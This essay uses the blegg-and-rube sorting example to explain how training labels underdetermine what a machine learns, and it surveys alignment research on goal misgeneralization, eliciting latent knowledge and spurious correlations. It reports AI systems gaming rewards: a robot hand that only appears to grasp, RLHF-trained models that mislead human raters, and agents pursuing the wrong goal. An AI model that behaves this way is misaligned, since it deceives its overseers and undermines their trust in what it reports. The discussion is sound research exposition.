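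Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias covers both kinds of tendency, since "act against people's interests" is a generalisation in the same sense as "blue things are bleggs". There is also no clear point at which a feature becomes too abstract for a preference for it to count as a bias. Whether a review is positive is far more abstract than the colour of an egg, and Si and colleagues called a preference for that feature a bias without much controversy.

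The objection does identify a practical difference. Anyone can use the linear network's starting weights and the units of measurement to calculate how it will sort a red egg, but nobody can yet predict a language model's character this way. Turner and colleagues could only measure which solution needed the smaller change to the weights after training models of both kinds. A developer who knew everything about the language model's architecture and had read all the bird names would still have had little reason to expect the model to mention the telegraph.

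## Labels and the category they were meant to convey

A developer who fine-tunes a model on old bird names may want it to learn only the names, but the examples don't specify that. Susan's labels don't specify their purpose either. She puts an egg in the blegg bin because it looks like a blegg, but the purpose of the sorting is to collect the vanadium inside. A machine trained on her labels could learn to sort by appearance, by what Susan would do, or by vanadium content, and on most objects all three give the same answer.

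### Three things to learn from one set of labels

Suppose the factory buys a sorting machine that can observe the five visible features and also has a sensor for metal. The factory trains it on Susan's choices. The table shows where three possible targets come apart:

| Object | "At least three of the five features" | Susan's choice | Metal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary-looking blegg with vanadium | blegg | blegg | blegg |
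| The same object, but Susan sneezes and drops it in the wrong bin | blegg | rube | blegg |
| Ordinary-looking blegg with palladium | blegg | blegg | rube |
| The same object, after Susan has put it through the scanner | blegg | rube | rube |

Of every 1,000 ordinary-looking bleggs, 20 contain palladium. If Susan sorts them by eye, a machine that copies her perfectly will misplace those 20 too. A manager who compares the machine's sorting with Susan's will report 100% accuracy, and one who cuts the objects open will report 98%.

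Now suppose the supply changes and half the bleggs are hard. Only 92% of hard bleggs contain vanadium, so the machine's agreement with the metal falls to 95%, halfway between 98% and 92%. Susan still puts hard eggs in the blegg bin, so the machine's agreement with her stays at 100%, and the first manager doesn't know that anything has changed.

A machine trained on the scanner's readings but limited to sorting by the five visible features would still put ordinary, purple and hard eggs in the blegg bin, unless misplaced palladium did far more damage than misplaced vanadium. It would learn how often each kind contains vanadium, so it could move the hard eggs if the damage did differ that much. A machine trained on Susan's labels couldn't, because she gives every hard egg the same label.

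### Careless labels and consistent mistakes

How much wrong labels matter depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose a simplified belt carries 10,000 eggs. Of these, 9,800 are ordinary and contain vanadium, while 200 come from a bad seam, are purple and hard, and contain palladium. Two sorters each put 2% of the eggs in the wrong bin. The first knows about the seam but carelessly misplaces eggs regardless of how they look. The second makes no careless mistakes but doesn't know about the seam, and puts all 200 purple, hard eggs with the bleggs.

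The careless sorter still puts about 196 of the 200 in the rube bin. A machine that learns the majority label this sorter gave each kind of egg will sort all 10,000 correctly, so it does better than the sorter. A machine trained on the consistent sorter's labels gets all 200 wrong. If half the eggs later come from the bad seam, the first machine still makes no mistakes and the second gets half the eggs wrong.

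Labeling each egg more than once corrects only careless mistakes. If the careless sorter labels each egg three times and the factory takes the majority, the error rate drops from 2% to about 0.12%. The consistent sorter gives the same wrong answer all three times. Hiring more sorters won't help either if none of them has heard about the seam.

### The argument of "Magical Categories"

In August 2008, six months after the factory story, Yudkowsky applied this kind of reasoning to advanced AI in *Magical Categories*. He criticised a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to build simple machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. More complex machines would then have what the simple ones learned built in as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce their behaviour.

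Yudkowsky had objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than people, it would recognize human expressions better than any person could. He thought it was unfair to assume that it could not make "discriminations that are trivial to current humans".

Yudkowsky's answer runs roughly as follows:

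1. A label is the result of a process in somebody's head, which draws on knowledge and wishes that the example doesn't contain. Labels are like a shadow of that process, and many different concepts cast the same shadow.
2. So many concepts fit the labels. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, and the number of ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to that number.
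3. Which of these concepts a machine extends to a new picture depends on how it performs induction.
4. Which extension is correct depends on what the people who supplied the labels want.
5. Some of their wishes never affected a label, because no example raised the issue. The machine cannot recover those wishes from the labels.
6. A machine can therefore match every label and still classify a new kind of object in a way its makers would reject.

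He illustrates the fifth step with Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was publicly disputed. If a machine learned from labelled pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece, the labels would not help it decide whether switching off life support is murder. Nobody there was on life support, so whoever labelled the pictures had no reason to think about it.

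Hibbard's position is stronger than the smiley-face example suggests. He proposed training a machine on voices and body language as well as smiles, and a microscopic smiley face has no voice or body language. He is surely right that a capable machine could tell one from a person. Yudkowsky grants this, but replies that telling two pictures apart is easy, since a program only has to check whether their pixels are identical. The hard part is knowing which differences matter. He points out that someone sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint. Likewise, a worker can see the red egg's color and still not know which bin it belongs in.

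Hibbard's promise of better-than-human accuracy also needs a standard of correctness. If that standard is a set of human labels, high accuracy on objects like the labelled ones doesn't guarantee accuracy on other objects.

Yudkowsky's six steps show that a mismatch is possible, but how likely it is depends on the machine's inductive bias, and he says little about what bias a real machine would have. One reader of the essay agreed with the general point but called the smiley faces wildly implausible. The reader's own example was an AI that drugs the water supply, making everyone deeply content in a way they would never have chosen. This is a better test of Hibbard's plan because the machine would be classifying the happy faces correctly.

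Yudkowsky ends with a similar point, that even a perfect smile detector would be a bad basis for a machine's values. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so the design would appear to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could force people's faces into permanent smiles. In the factory, a machine that earns a point for every object Susan would call a blegg could earn more points by painting rubes blue and gluing fur on them than by finding more bleggs.

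### The tanks that probably never were

*Magical Categories* illustrates the danger of hidden patterns with a well-known story about the US Army. Researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it classified the rest correctly. But when the Pentagon tested the network on its own photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

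Yudkowsky wrote that the story might not be true and that he had never found the original source. The essayist Gwern Branwen later searched for it and concluded in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that the experiment probably never happened. The versions disagree about the decade, whose tanks they were and which pictures were sunny, and none can be traced to a report of the experiment. In one version, the pictures differed because the laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently.

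The tank story may come from two events in the 1960s. Laveen Kanal and a colleague built a system that recognised tanks in aerial photographs, and published a paper about it in 1964. The system worked well enough that the Army classified the final reports. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk on such a system about half a century earlier and suggesting that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have confirmed his suspicion, and it may not have applied to Kanal's system, since his group had considered a processing step that removes overall brightness.

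Branwen thinks the story exaggerates a real problem. In a 2011 experiment, a program that recognised cars in one collection of photographs scored 57% there and 36% on another. That is a serious loss, but the program had clearly learned something about cars.

In 2022 a company called Aligned AI deliberately recreated the story. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, describes how they collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark ones, and fine-tuned an image model called CLIP on them. The model separated the training pictures perfectly, but it could not separate new pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely linked. The company's software then produced a second classifier that also fitted the labels and did recognise tanks in the new pictures.

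The account gives no accuracy figures, and the company was promoting its own method. The re-creation does show that a network with broad earlier training can still learn to sort by brightness. Branwen had thought this highly unlikely with a normal training procedure and the usual checks. The result doesn't refute him, because the researchers chose the pictures to make the network fail.

In the legend, the researchers tested the network on photographs they had held back, but the test was useless because those photographs came from the same cloudy and sunny days. Similarly, the manager could hold back half of Susan's labels to check the machine and still learn nothing about the metal.

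### Did language models answer the argument?

Present-day language models readily generate explanations that a microscopic smiley face is not a happy person, and nobody had to label any smiley faces to train them to do this. Pretraining seems to have supplied the bias that Yudkowsky thought a machine might lack, which suggests that his argument was too pessimistic.

Matthew Barnett raises a related objection in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He considers whether leading figures at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, should now think that giving an AI human values is easier than they expected. His evidence is that GPT-4 seems to follow people's directions and respect moral limits fairly well. He stresses that he is not claiming they expected AI to be unable to understand human values.

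Language models weaken the fifth step of Yudkowsky's argument more than any other. The step holds for a machine trained only on labelled pictures of ancient Greeks, but a language model has also been trained on arguments about life support, including the Schiavo case, so it can draw on considerations that never affected those labels. It would still have to extend what people have said in its own way when given a dilemma that nobody has written about.

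Some readers of this debate think the two sides mean different things by "human values". One side means what people say when asked, and the other means what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. A model that answers moral questions as an average person would has learned human values in the first sense, which is a considerable achievement. In the factory example, this corresponds to predicting Susan's labels, while values in the second sense correspond to the metal.

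Yudkowsky's side usually replies that knowing a category is different from acting on it. Rob Bensinger, then at MIRI, summed this up in the title of his essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. If the factory rewards its machine for agreeing with Susan, the machine may detect palladium in a blue egg and know which bin the factory would want, but still put the egg in the blegg bin to match Susan's label.

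In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it. He finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that good behaviour generalises well, as many other properties of trained models do. His view is reasonable for GPT-4's ordinary behaviour, but the experiments with insecure code count somewhat against it. Training on a few thousand examples of such code made GPT-4o give hostile answers on unrelated subjects, though it could presumably still explain what "harmful" means.

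There is also a reason to expect knowledge to be more robust than goals. If a machine wrongly believes that a hard egg contains vanadium, opening the egg will reveal the mistake. But if a machine aims to agree with Susan, finding palladium in an egg she called a blegg gives it no reason to change its aim, because it did agree with her.

### Two reporters

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, examines whether people could simply ask the machine what it knows. Its example is an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, forecasts what the vault's cameras will show. To do this well, it presumably has to represent what is happening in the vault, including things the cameras miss. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera,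 the predictor may represent the theft even though the footage looks normal.

People then train a second part, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They supply the correct answers for cases they can check. Two very different reporters could result:

- The *direct translator* reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond.
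- The *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the footage would believe, and reports that.

Both give the right answer whenever people can tell what has happened. They differ when the footage would fool a person, which is when people need the reporter. More labels of the same kind will not distinguish between them, just as the worker could not learn from additional perfect bleggs and rubes whether to sort by colour or shape.

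Mistaken labels make things worse, because they favour the human simulator. Suppose Susan sorts 1,000 ordinary-looking bleggs by eye, and a machine that reports the metal gives a different answer from hers on 20 of them. A machine that predicts her labels would match all 1,000. On the compression account of learning, correcting the mismatches takes about 0.14 bits per object, or 1,400 bits over 10,000 objects. A machine that learned this way would therefore end up predicting Susan's labels even if the rule for doing so took 1,000 bits longer to state.

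The people doing the training need to avoid labels they aren't sure of. If Susan scans every object before labelling it, and the scanner is always right, both kinds of machine fit all her labels, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias. Christiano and his co-authors considered rewarding reporters for being simple or fast, but they could describe situations in which training would still produce the human simulator. For instance, the predictor might represent the vault in terms so unlike ours that translating them is harder than imitating a person.

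This was a worst-case analysis, and later experiments suggest that models often do represent the truth in a form that people can read. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could usually recover the correct answer even when the models gave the wrong one. But the researchers knew all the correct answers and had created the errors.

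Methods that don't use labels can pick up someone's opinion instead of the truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), tested techniques meant to find what a model represents as true. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each prompt, one leading technique often identified Alice's opinion instead, which is the equivalent of Susan's verdict.

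### When the labels are ratings

Many AI companies train language models with a *reward model*, a network that learns from human ratings to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The main model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. So the reward model is designed to predict the equivalent of Susan's choice, which is a problem if people can't tell which answer is better.

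*Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes an early case in which people rated video clips of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

Language models can do something similar with arguments. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Training on human feedback made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. People accepted wrong answers more often than before, by about 24% on questions about long texts and 18% on programming tasks. Their mistakes depended on how convincing an answer looked, which the model had learned to increase, so the mistakes would not average out over many ratings.

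Giving the raters more time or better tools makes their judgements more accurate, as the scanner does for Susan, but it doesn't help determine what to scan for.

### Who draws the boundary?

In Zack Davis's short story *Blegg Mode*, a later variation on the factory, somebody has altered rubes to look like bleggs. These "adapted bleggs" are blue, egg-shaped and furred, but they are hard, do not glow, and 90% of them contain palladium. The worker at first wants to count them as bleggs, to respect the apparent wishes of whoever altered them, but finds herself treating them as a third category. Davis intended the story as an allegory of a dispute about transgender people, and some readers objected to the comparison. The question the story raises about categories can be discussed without the allegory.

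Davis argues that a category should help people predict what they can't yet see. The objects form two clusters by colour, shape and texture alone, but three when the worker also considers firmness, glow and metal. If a tenth of the blue, furred eggs are adapted, then 1,000 such eggs include 900 ordinary ones, 18 of which contain palladium, and 100 adapted ones, 90 of which contain palladium. A worker who puts all 1,000 in the blegg bin misplaces 108, while one who recognises the adapted eggs and puts them with the rubes misplaces 28 (18 ordinary eggs with palladium and 10 adapted eggs with vanadium).

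One critic replied that the worker doesn't need categories at all. Let *X* be what the worker can observe about an object and *Y* what the worker can't, and let *U* be the value of putting it in a particular bin. The worker should choose the blegg bin exactly when

E[*U*(blegg bin, *X*, *Y*) | *X*] > E[*U*(rube bin, *X*, *Y*) | *X*],

that is, when the average value of doing so, given what the worker has observed, is higher. On this view, a category is at best a handy shortcut for the calculation. Davis agreed, but said he was interested in which shortcuts suit a mind that can't do the full calculation. The answer depends partly on the objects. If they varied evenly from blue eggs to red cubes, there would be no natural place for a boundary, and a scoring system would work better.

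A different critic doubted Davis's test for a worthwhile new category, which is that easily observed features should predict features that matter but are hard to observe. The critic pointed out that physicists distinguish two isotopes of uranium because the difference matters to them, and would do so even if it were hard to detect. The 2% of ordinary bleggs that contain palladium might also be worth a category, although nobody can pick them out by eye. The critic added that several ways of dividing the same objects can be about equally good, depending on what people want. Davis thinks such ties are rare once the purpose is settled.

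Despite their disagreement, both sides accept that people's purposes determine which properties matter, and that facts about the objects then determine which boundaries predict those properties well. Davis's critics are right that nothing in the eggs makes vanadium the property to care about, but wanting the adapted eggs to contain vanadium doesn't change whether they do, as Davis points out.

In the factory, whoever decides what to sell also decides how the objects should be sorted. Susan's labels are evidence of that decision, but they can become out of date. If the owner starts selling the objects as ornaments, chosen for their colour and shape, the adapted eggs belong with the bleggs. Last year Susan put them with the rubes because they contained palladium, and a machine trained on those labels will keep putting them there.

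## What to do with an object the examples do not settle

The machine would do less damage if it could detect when last year's labels no longer determine where an object belongs. In 2020 Stuart Armstrong described many such failures as model splintering and used bleggs and rubes to explain how they arise.

### When a reward splinters

Armstrong's *model* has three parts. *F* is the set of features it uses, such as colour and texture. *E* is the set of environments in which it applies, for example a belt that carries only ordinary bleggs and rubes. *Q* is a probability distribution that predicts some features from others. On that belt, it predicts that a red object will be smooth.

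A *refinement* is a better model that still covers everything the old one did. Suppose a machine gets a point for each red object it puts in the rube bin, and then starts to record shape, texture and glow as well as colour. It can now restate its reward using the new features, and any version that gives every old object the same points as before will fit. For example, it could count red objects, count cubes, or take any weighted sum of the four rube features whose weights add up to 1.

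Some of the weights can be negative. In Armstrong's example, the machine learns to give each object it puts in the rube bin the score

cube + 0.5 × smooth + 0.5 × dark − red,

where each word stands for 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. ("Dark" means that it doesn't glow.) The supervisor who labels the objects looks only at colour.

| Object | Supervisor's score | Machine's score |
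| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 |
| Red, otherwise a blegg | 1 | −1 |
| Blue, otherwise a rube | 0 | 2 |

The machine classifies every training object as the supervisor does, although it counts redness against an object being a rube. The mistake would stay hidden even if the machine could detect only an object's colour, because it would use *Q* to infer that a red object is also a smooth, dark cube and give it a score of 1.

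The reward *splinters* when it has several natural restatements that disagree about objects in the new environments. For example, a single red, furred cube among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs splinters the reward, because "count red objects" and "count smooth objects" now give different totals. Adding features is not enough to splinter it. If the machine learns to distinguish reddish purple from bluish purple, but every rube is on the red side and every blegg on the blue side, the restatements still agree.

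The word "natural" is essential, because the rule "count red objects, except this one" also fits the past examples. If such rules were allowed, every new object would splinter every reward. Armstrong excludes them by requiring restatements to be simple, so his definition faces the problem that Goodman raised with "grue".

Armstrong also proposes a way to measure how much the disagreement matters. Suppose that "red things are rubes" and "cubes are rubes" are equally plausible, and that 10 of the next 100 objects are red eggs or blue cubes. A machine with the right rule could sort all 100 correctly, but one without it would get only 95 right on average, because either choice for each of the ten is wrong under one of the rules. The gap of five objects measures the splintering, and above some threshold the machine should ask for help or become more cautious.

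One reader objected that a change in the world differs from a change in the model. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs may learn to sort by colour and then fail on a white cat, although its features and probabilities have not changed. Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered if the same remedies might work in both cases. The reader replied that it matters for prevention, because developers can watch the environment for the first kind of change but have to alter the learning system to prevent the second. This seems right, and the red egg is an example of the first kind, because the worker could see colour and shape all along.

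Another reader imagined that the factory's manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave them there, but this exception is unnatural under Armstrong's definition. It becomes simple if the robot has a feature for "in the display case". So the robot's developers need to give it the right features, which is hard to ensure in advance.

### Asking Susan

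The machine can ask Susan about an unclear object, but the number of questions it needs depends on which rules it considers possible. Suppose it has seen a perfect blegg and a perfect rube, and assumes that a blegg is any object with all of a set of required features. It can then find out which features are required by asking about five objects, each a perfect blegg with one feature changed. Four questions would not always be enough, because 31 rules of this kind fit the examples and four yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 16. If it considers every rule possible, it has to ask about all 30 unseen kinds of object.

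With more features, nobody can label every kind of object, so the machine has to select which ones to have labelled. The usual approach in *active learning* is to select the objects the machine is least certain about. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) show in *Active Learning of Robust Models* how this can fail. If a misleading feature nearly always accompanies the right one in training, the machine relies partly on the misleading feature. It is then confidently wrong about many objects in which the two conflict, so it never selects them. It selects objects near its dividing line instead, and learns little from their labels because it would have sorted many of them correctly anyway.

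The factory's linear network can fail in the same way. If all its weight is on colour, every object gets a total of exactly +1 or −1. A red egg gets the same total as a perfect rube, so the network classifies both with equal confidence, and the total gives no reason to ask about either.

Nishikawa-Toomey and her co-authors propose using records of where each object came from, such as the camera that took a photograph or the country where it was taken. They average the learner's uncertainty over the objects from each source, then ask about objects from the sources with the highest averages. Asking equally often about every source could waste questions. With photographs of birds, for example, Spain and Portugal may have much the same species while Iceland has different ones. They report that their method improves accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. The method helps only if the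 sources differ in a relevant way. If every truck brings the factory the same mixture of objects, knowing which truck an object came from doesn't help.

### Declining to answer

A machine that has to take objects as they arrive can still leave some of them unsorted. In the "knows what it knows" framework, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, a learner sorts an object only if all the remaining rules agree on it, as in candidate elimination. Otherwise it outputs "don't know" and a person supplies the label.

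*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, discusses this as one approach to *inductive ambiguity identification*, which means detecting when the training examples leave an answer open and asking a person only in those cases. One of its examples came from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. A classifier in his laboratory was remarkably good at identifying bugs on microscope slides, but it relied on the size of the bubbles in the slides. The bubbles differed because the laboratory had prepared the slides of different bugs on different days. An ideal learner would have detected that it had never seen one kind of bug with the other's bubbles, and asked a person.

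A learner with a finite list of rules can decline to classify only a limited number of objects, because the label it receives after each one eliminates at least one rule. With 31 templates, the limit is 30. Suppose the true rule requires all five blegg features. If the five objects that lack just one feature arrive first, the machine declines only those five. If the objects arrive in order from the most rube-like to the most blegg-like, each label eliminates just one template, and the machine declines all 30 mixed kinds, as many as a machine that allowed every possible rule would decline.

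The framework can also guarantee that the learner makes no serious mistakes, but only if the true rule is on its list. Otherwise the learner can become certain of a wrong rule, like the worker who was left with only "opaque things are bleggs". A 2011 version relaxes the requirement that the list contain the true rule, but Taylor and colleagues note that the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules. They also report that efficient methods were known only for simple sets of rules, which do not include neural networks.

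Another method, *conformal prediction*, gives a set of possible labels that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as about 95% of the time. It assumes that new objects resemble the old ones, and even a 5% error rate is too high if one mistake could be disastrous.

If no one is available to answer, the machine can choose an action that is acceptable under all the remaining rules, such as putting the red egg in a third tray. Armstrong suggests that machines should become more conservative the more their reward splinters. One extreme version judges every action by its lowest score under any possible reward. If the list of possible rewards is long enough, almost every action scores badly under at least one, and the machine may do nothing useful.

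### Keeping more than one rule

The machine can also learn several rules that fit and choose between them later. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes one way to do this, called DivDis. The researchers train a neural network with two or more outputs, or *heads*, each of which has to get the labelled examples right. They also train the heads to give statistically independent answers on a second batch of objects, which has no labels. They then obtain labels for a few of the objects on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets the most of these right.

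This works only if the second batch contains mixed objects. On perfect bleggs and rubes, a colour head and a shape head always agree, and they could disagree only if one of them got a label wrong. If red eggs and blue cubes arrive in the afternoon, the heads can fit all the morning's labels and still give independent answers. The mixed objects also make the search manageable. More than a billion rules fit the morning's labels, but the machine only has to account for how they differ on objects that turn up.

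Training the heads to give opposite answers on the new objects would be less useful, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to the colour head would still be sorting by colour.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds. In training, every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. On Shah's pictures of digits and vehicles, one label was enough to identify the better head. DivDis did less well on photographs of celebrities, where the misleading feature did not always predict the label in training. It got 55% right in the worst group, while a rival method tuned with group labels reached 81%.

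Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, turned the problem into a test called HappyFaces. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes photographs of faces with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on them. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces always have "SAD". The unlabelled pictures also include smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling ones marked "HAPPY". From these pictures, a program has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words.

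The test pictures contain all four combinations in equal numbers, so a program that gets the matching pictures right and guesses on the others will score 0.75. The company's method scored 0.925 when 10% of the unlabelled pictures were mixed, and averaged 0.903 as that share ranged from 0% to 30%.

One commenter thought this was a clustering problem. A program could divide the unlabelled pictures into four groups, find the two that match the labelled pictures, and pair each of the other two with one of them. The two possible pairings give the two classifiers. The commenter didn't expect this simple method to win, but it shows how much it helps a program to be told to produce exactly two classifiers, since the machine in the factory isn't told how many rules to look for.

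*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE. The user specifies a minimum share of mixed objects, say 10%. If there are 1,000 unlabelled objects, ACE finds the 100 on which its heads already disagree most and trains the heads to disagree more confidently about those, but not about the other 900.

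ACE's performance depends on the user's estimate of how many new examples are mixed. Across six datasets, the version set to 10% did best when 10% of the new examples were mixed. The version set to 50% did best when at least half were mixed, but did badly when fewer were. If the estimate is too high, ACE has to make the heads disagree about ordinary objects too. DivDis did best when half the examples were mixed. The method in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which trains networks to disagree as much as possible on new examples, did best when all of them were mixed.

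The right rule may also be missing from the rules a machine keeps. Suppose its two heads sort by colour and by shape, but Susan's rule is "at least three of the five features". If the machine sorts with the colour head, it will missort 10 of the 32 kinds of object. The heads disagree on eight of these, so the machine could refer them to Susan. On the other two, such as a red cube that is furred, flexible and opaque, both heads give the same wrong answer, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

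*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, a 2024 conference paper, reports that adding more rules did not in practice make up for a poor choice of design. On standard tests, using the second-best design instead of the best reduced accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

### One question about a coin

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied ACE to the game in which an agent learned to go right instead of getting the coin. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without any reward. ACE compared images from these levels with images from the original levels and produced two possible rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two. For another agent, a person compared a typical picture for each reward and chose the correct one, which supplied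 one bit of information.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| Always moves or jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human answer | 71.70% |

The agent with one human answer also turned back for a coin that the ordinary agent ignored, so it seems to have been pursuing the coin. Armstrong and colleagues present the CoinRun problem as solved, but this agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. They give no score for an agent rewarded for coins in random places, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem remains. ACE was also proprietary, so others could not easily check the result.

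One reader argued that an AI capable of scientific research would not need this help, because scientists routinely notice when two hypotheses fit the same evidence and design a test to tell them apart. Such an AI would probably notice that the coin had moved, but it might not care which goal people had meant.

### Varying the examples

The developers can also move the coin during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the paper that introduced the CoinRun problem, reports that agents ignored the coin less often when more of their training levels placed it randomly. Training does not have to cover every possible position. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to get coins anywhere in the level.

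This is easy when someone suspects that the coin's position is the problem. If nobody knows which feature is misleading, researchers can train a network on data from several environments and look for features that predict the label equally well in all of them. Suppose two quarries supply the factory, and Susan sorts by texture. Furred objects are blue 95% of the time at one quarry and 70% at the other. Colour predicts her labels better at the first quarry than at the second, but texture predicts them equally well at both, so a network trained to rely on stable features will use texture.

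If furred objects are blue 95% of the time at both quarries, comparing the quarries doesn't help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a general version of this. If the misleading features vary in the same way in every environment, even unlimited data may not identify the right features. When the environments do differ in this respect, a few very different ones can be more useful than many similar ones. In one case the paper analyses, doubling the difference between environments cuts the number of examples needed to a quarter. Even when the data are sufficient in principle, an efficient program may not be able to find the answer.

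Methods designed to generalise to new environments have had mixed results in practice. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison on images by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in which such methods did little better than ordinary training.

Average scores can also make the problem look smaller than it is. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on new data too, and many researchers have taken this as a sign that misleading features are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that this pattern can result from averaging over different kinds of new examples.

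Suppose two machines in the factory sort by colour when the correct rule is shape. One reads colour correctly 90% of the time and the other always does. A new belt brings 90 ordinary objects and 10 mixed ones, which are red eggs or blue cubes. The first machine sorts about 81 of the ordinary objects correctly, and about one of the mixed ones because it misreads the colour. The second sorts all the ordinary objects correctly and none of the mixed ones. The second machine has the higher average, 90% compared with about 82%, although it relies more consistently on the wrong feature.

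### Explaining the examples

A developer can also explain to a language model why the examples look as they do. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and applied them to other subjects. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. When tested without the instruction, this model answered in English but still often used capitals.

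The proposed explanation is that the instruction already leads the model to predict Spanish. Training changes a model more when its predictions are further from the examples, so these examples do little to teach it to use Spanish in general.

Two of their experiments support this. In one, an instruction worded like a successful one, but with no mention of the unwanted behaviour, did not protect against it. In the other, they taught a smaller model to associate the name "Alice" with capital letters, and an instruction that relied on this association worked only after the model had learned it.

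The method also reduced the broad hostility that can follow from training on insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples made the model much less hostile when the instruction was absent, though it still wrote insecure code. Training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, had also made it hostile, and the same instruction reduced that hostility. Tan and colleagues think the earlier control group, in which users requested insecure code for a class, avoided the problem for a similar reason.

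Inoculation does not necessarily remove the unwanted behaviour. The instruction "You write insecure code" could still bring out the broader hostility during testing, even though the researchers had not used it in training. They do not fully understand why. The GPT-4.1 model inoculated against Spanish also learned less thoroughly to use capitals. A developer also has to notice an unwanted habit before describing it, so someone who has not noticed that all the bleggs are a little larger than the rubes cannot warn a model about size.

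Other methods also have drawbacks. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of using a limited amount of data about good behaviour to stop a model from learning too broad a lesson. It found a consistent trade-off between teaching the new skill and preserving the model's good behaviour.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a way to find the unwanted habit without anyone describing it. It assumes that the connection between the habit and the task is surprising to a model that has read a lot of ordinary text, and therefore has an especially strong effect on the model's weights early in fine-tuning. The method would probably miss a connection that was already common in that text, just as a worker who had seen only blue eggs and red cubes in every previous factory would find nothing odd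 about the morning's belt.
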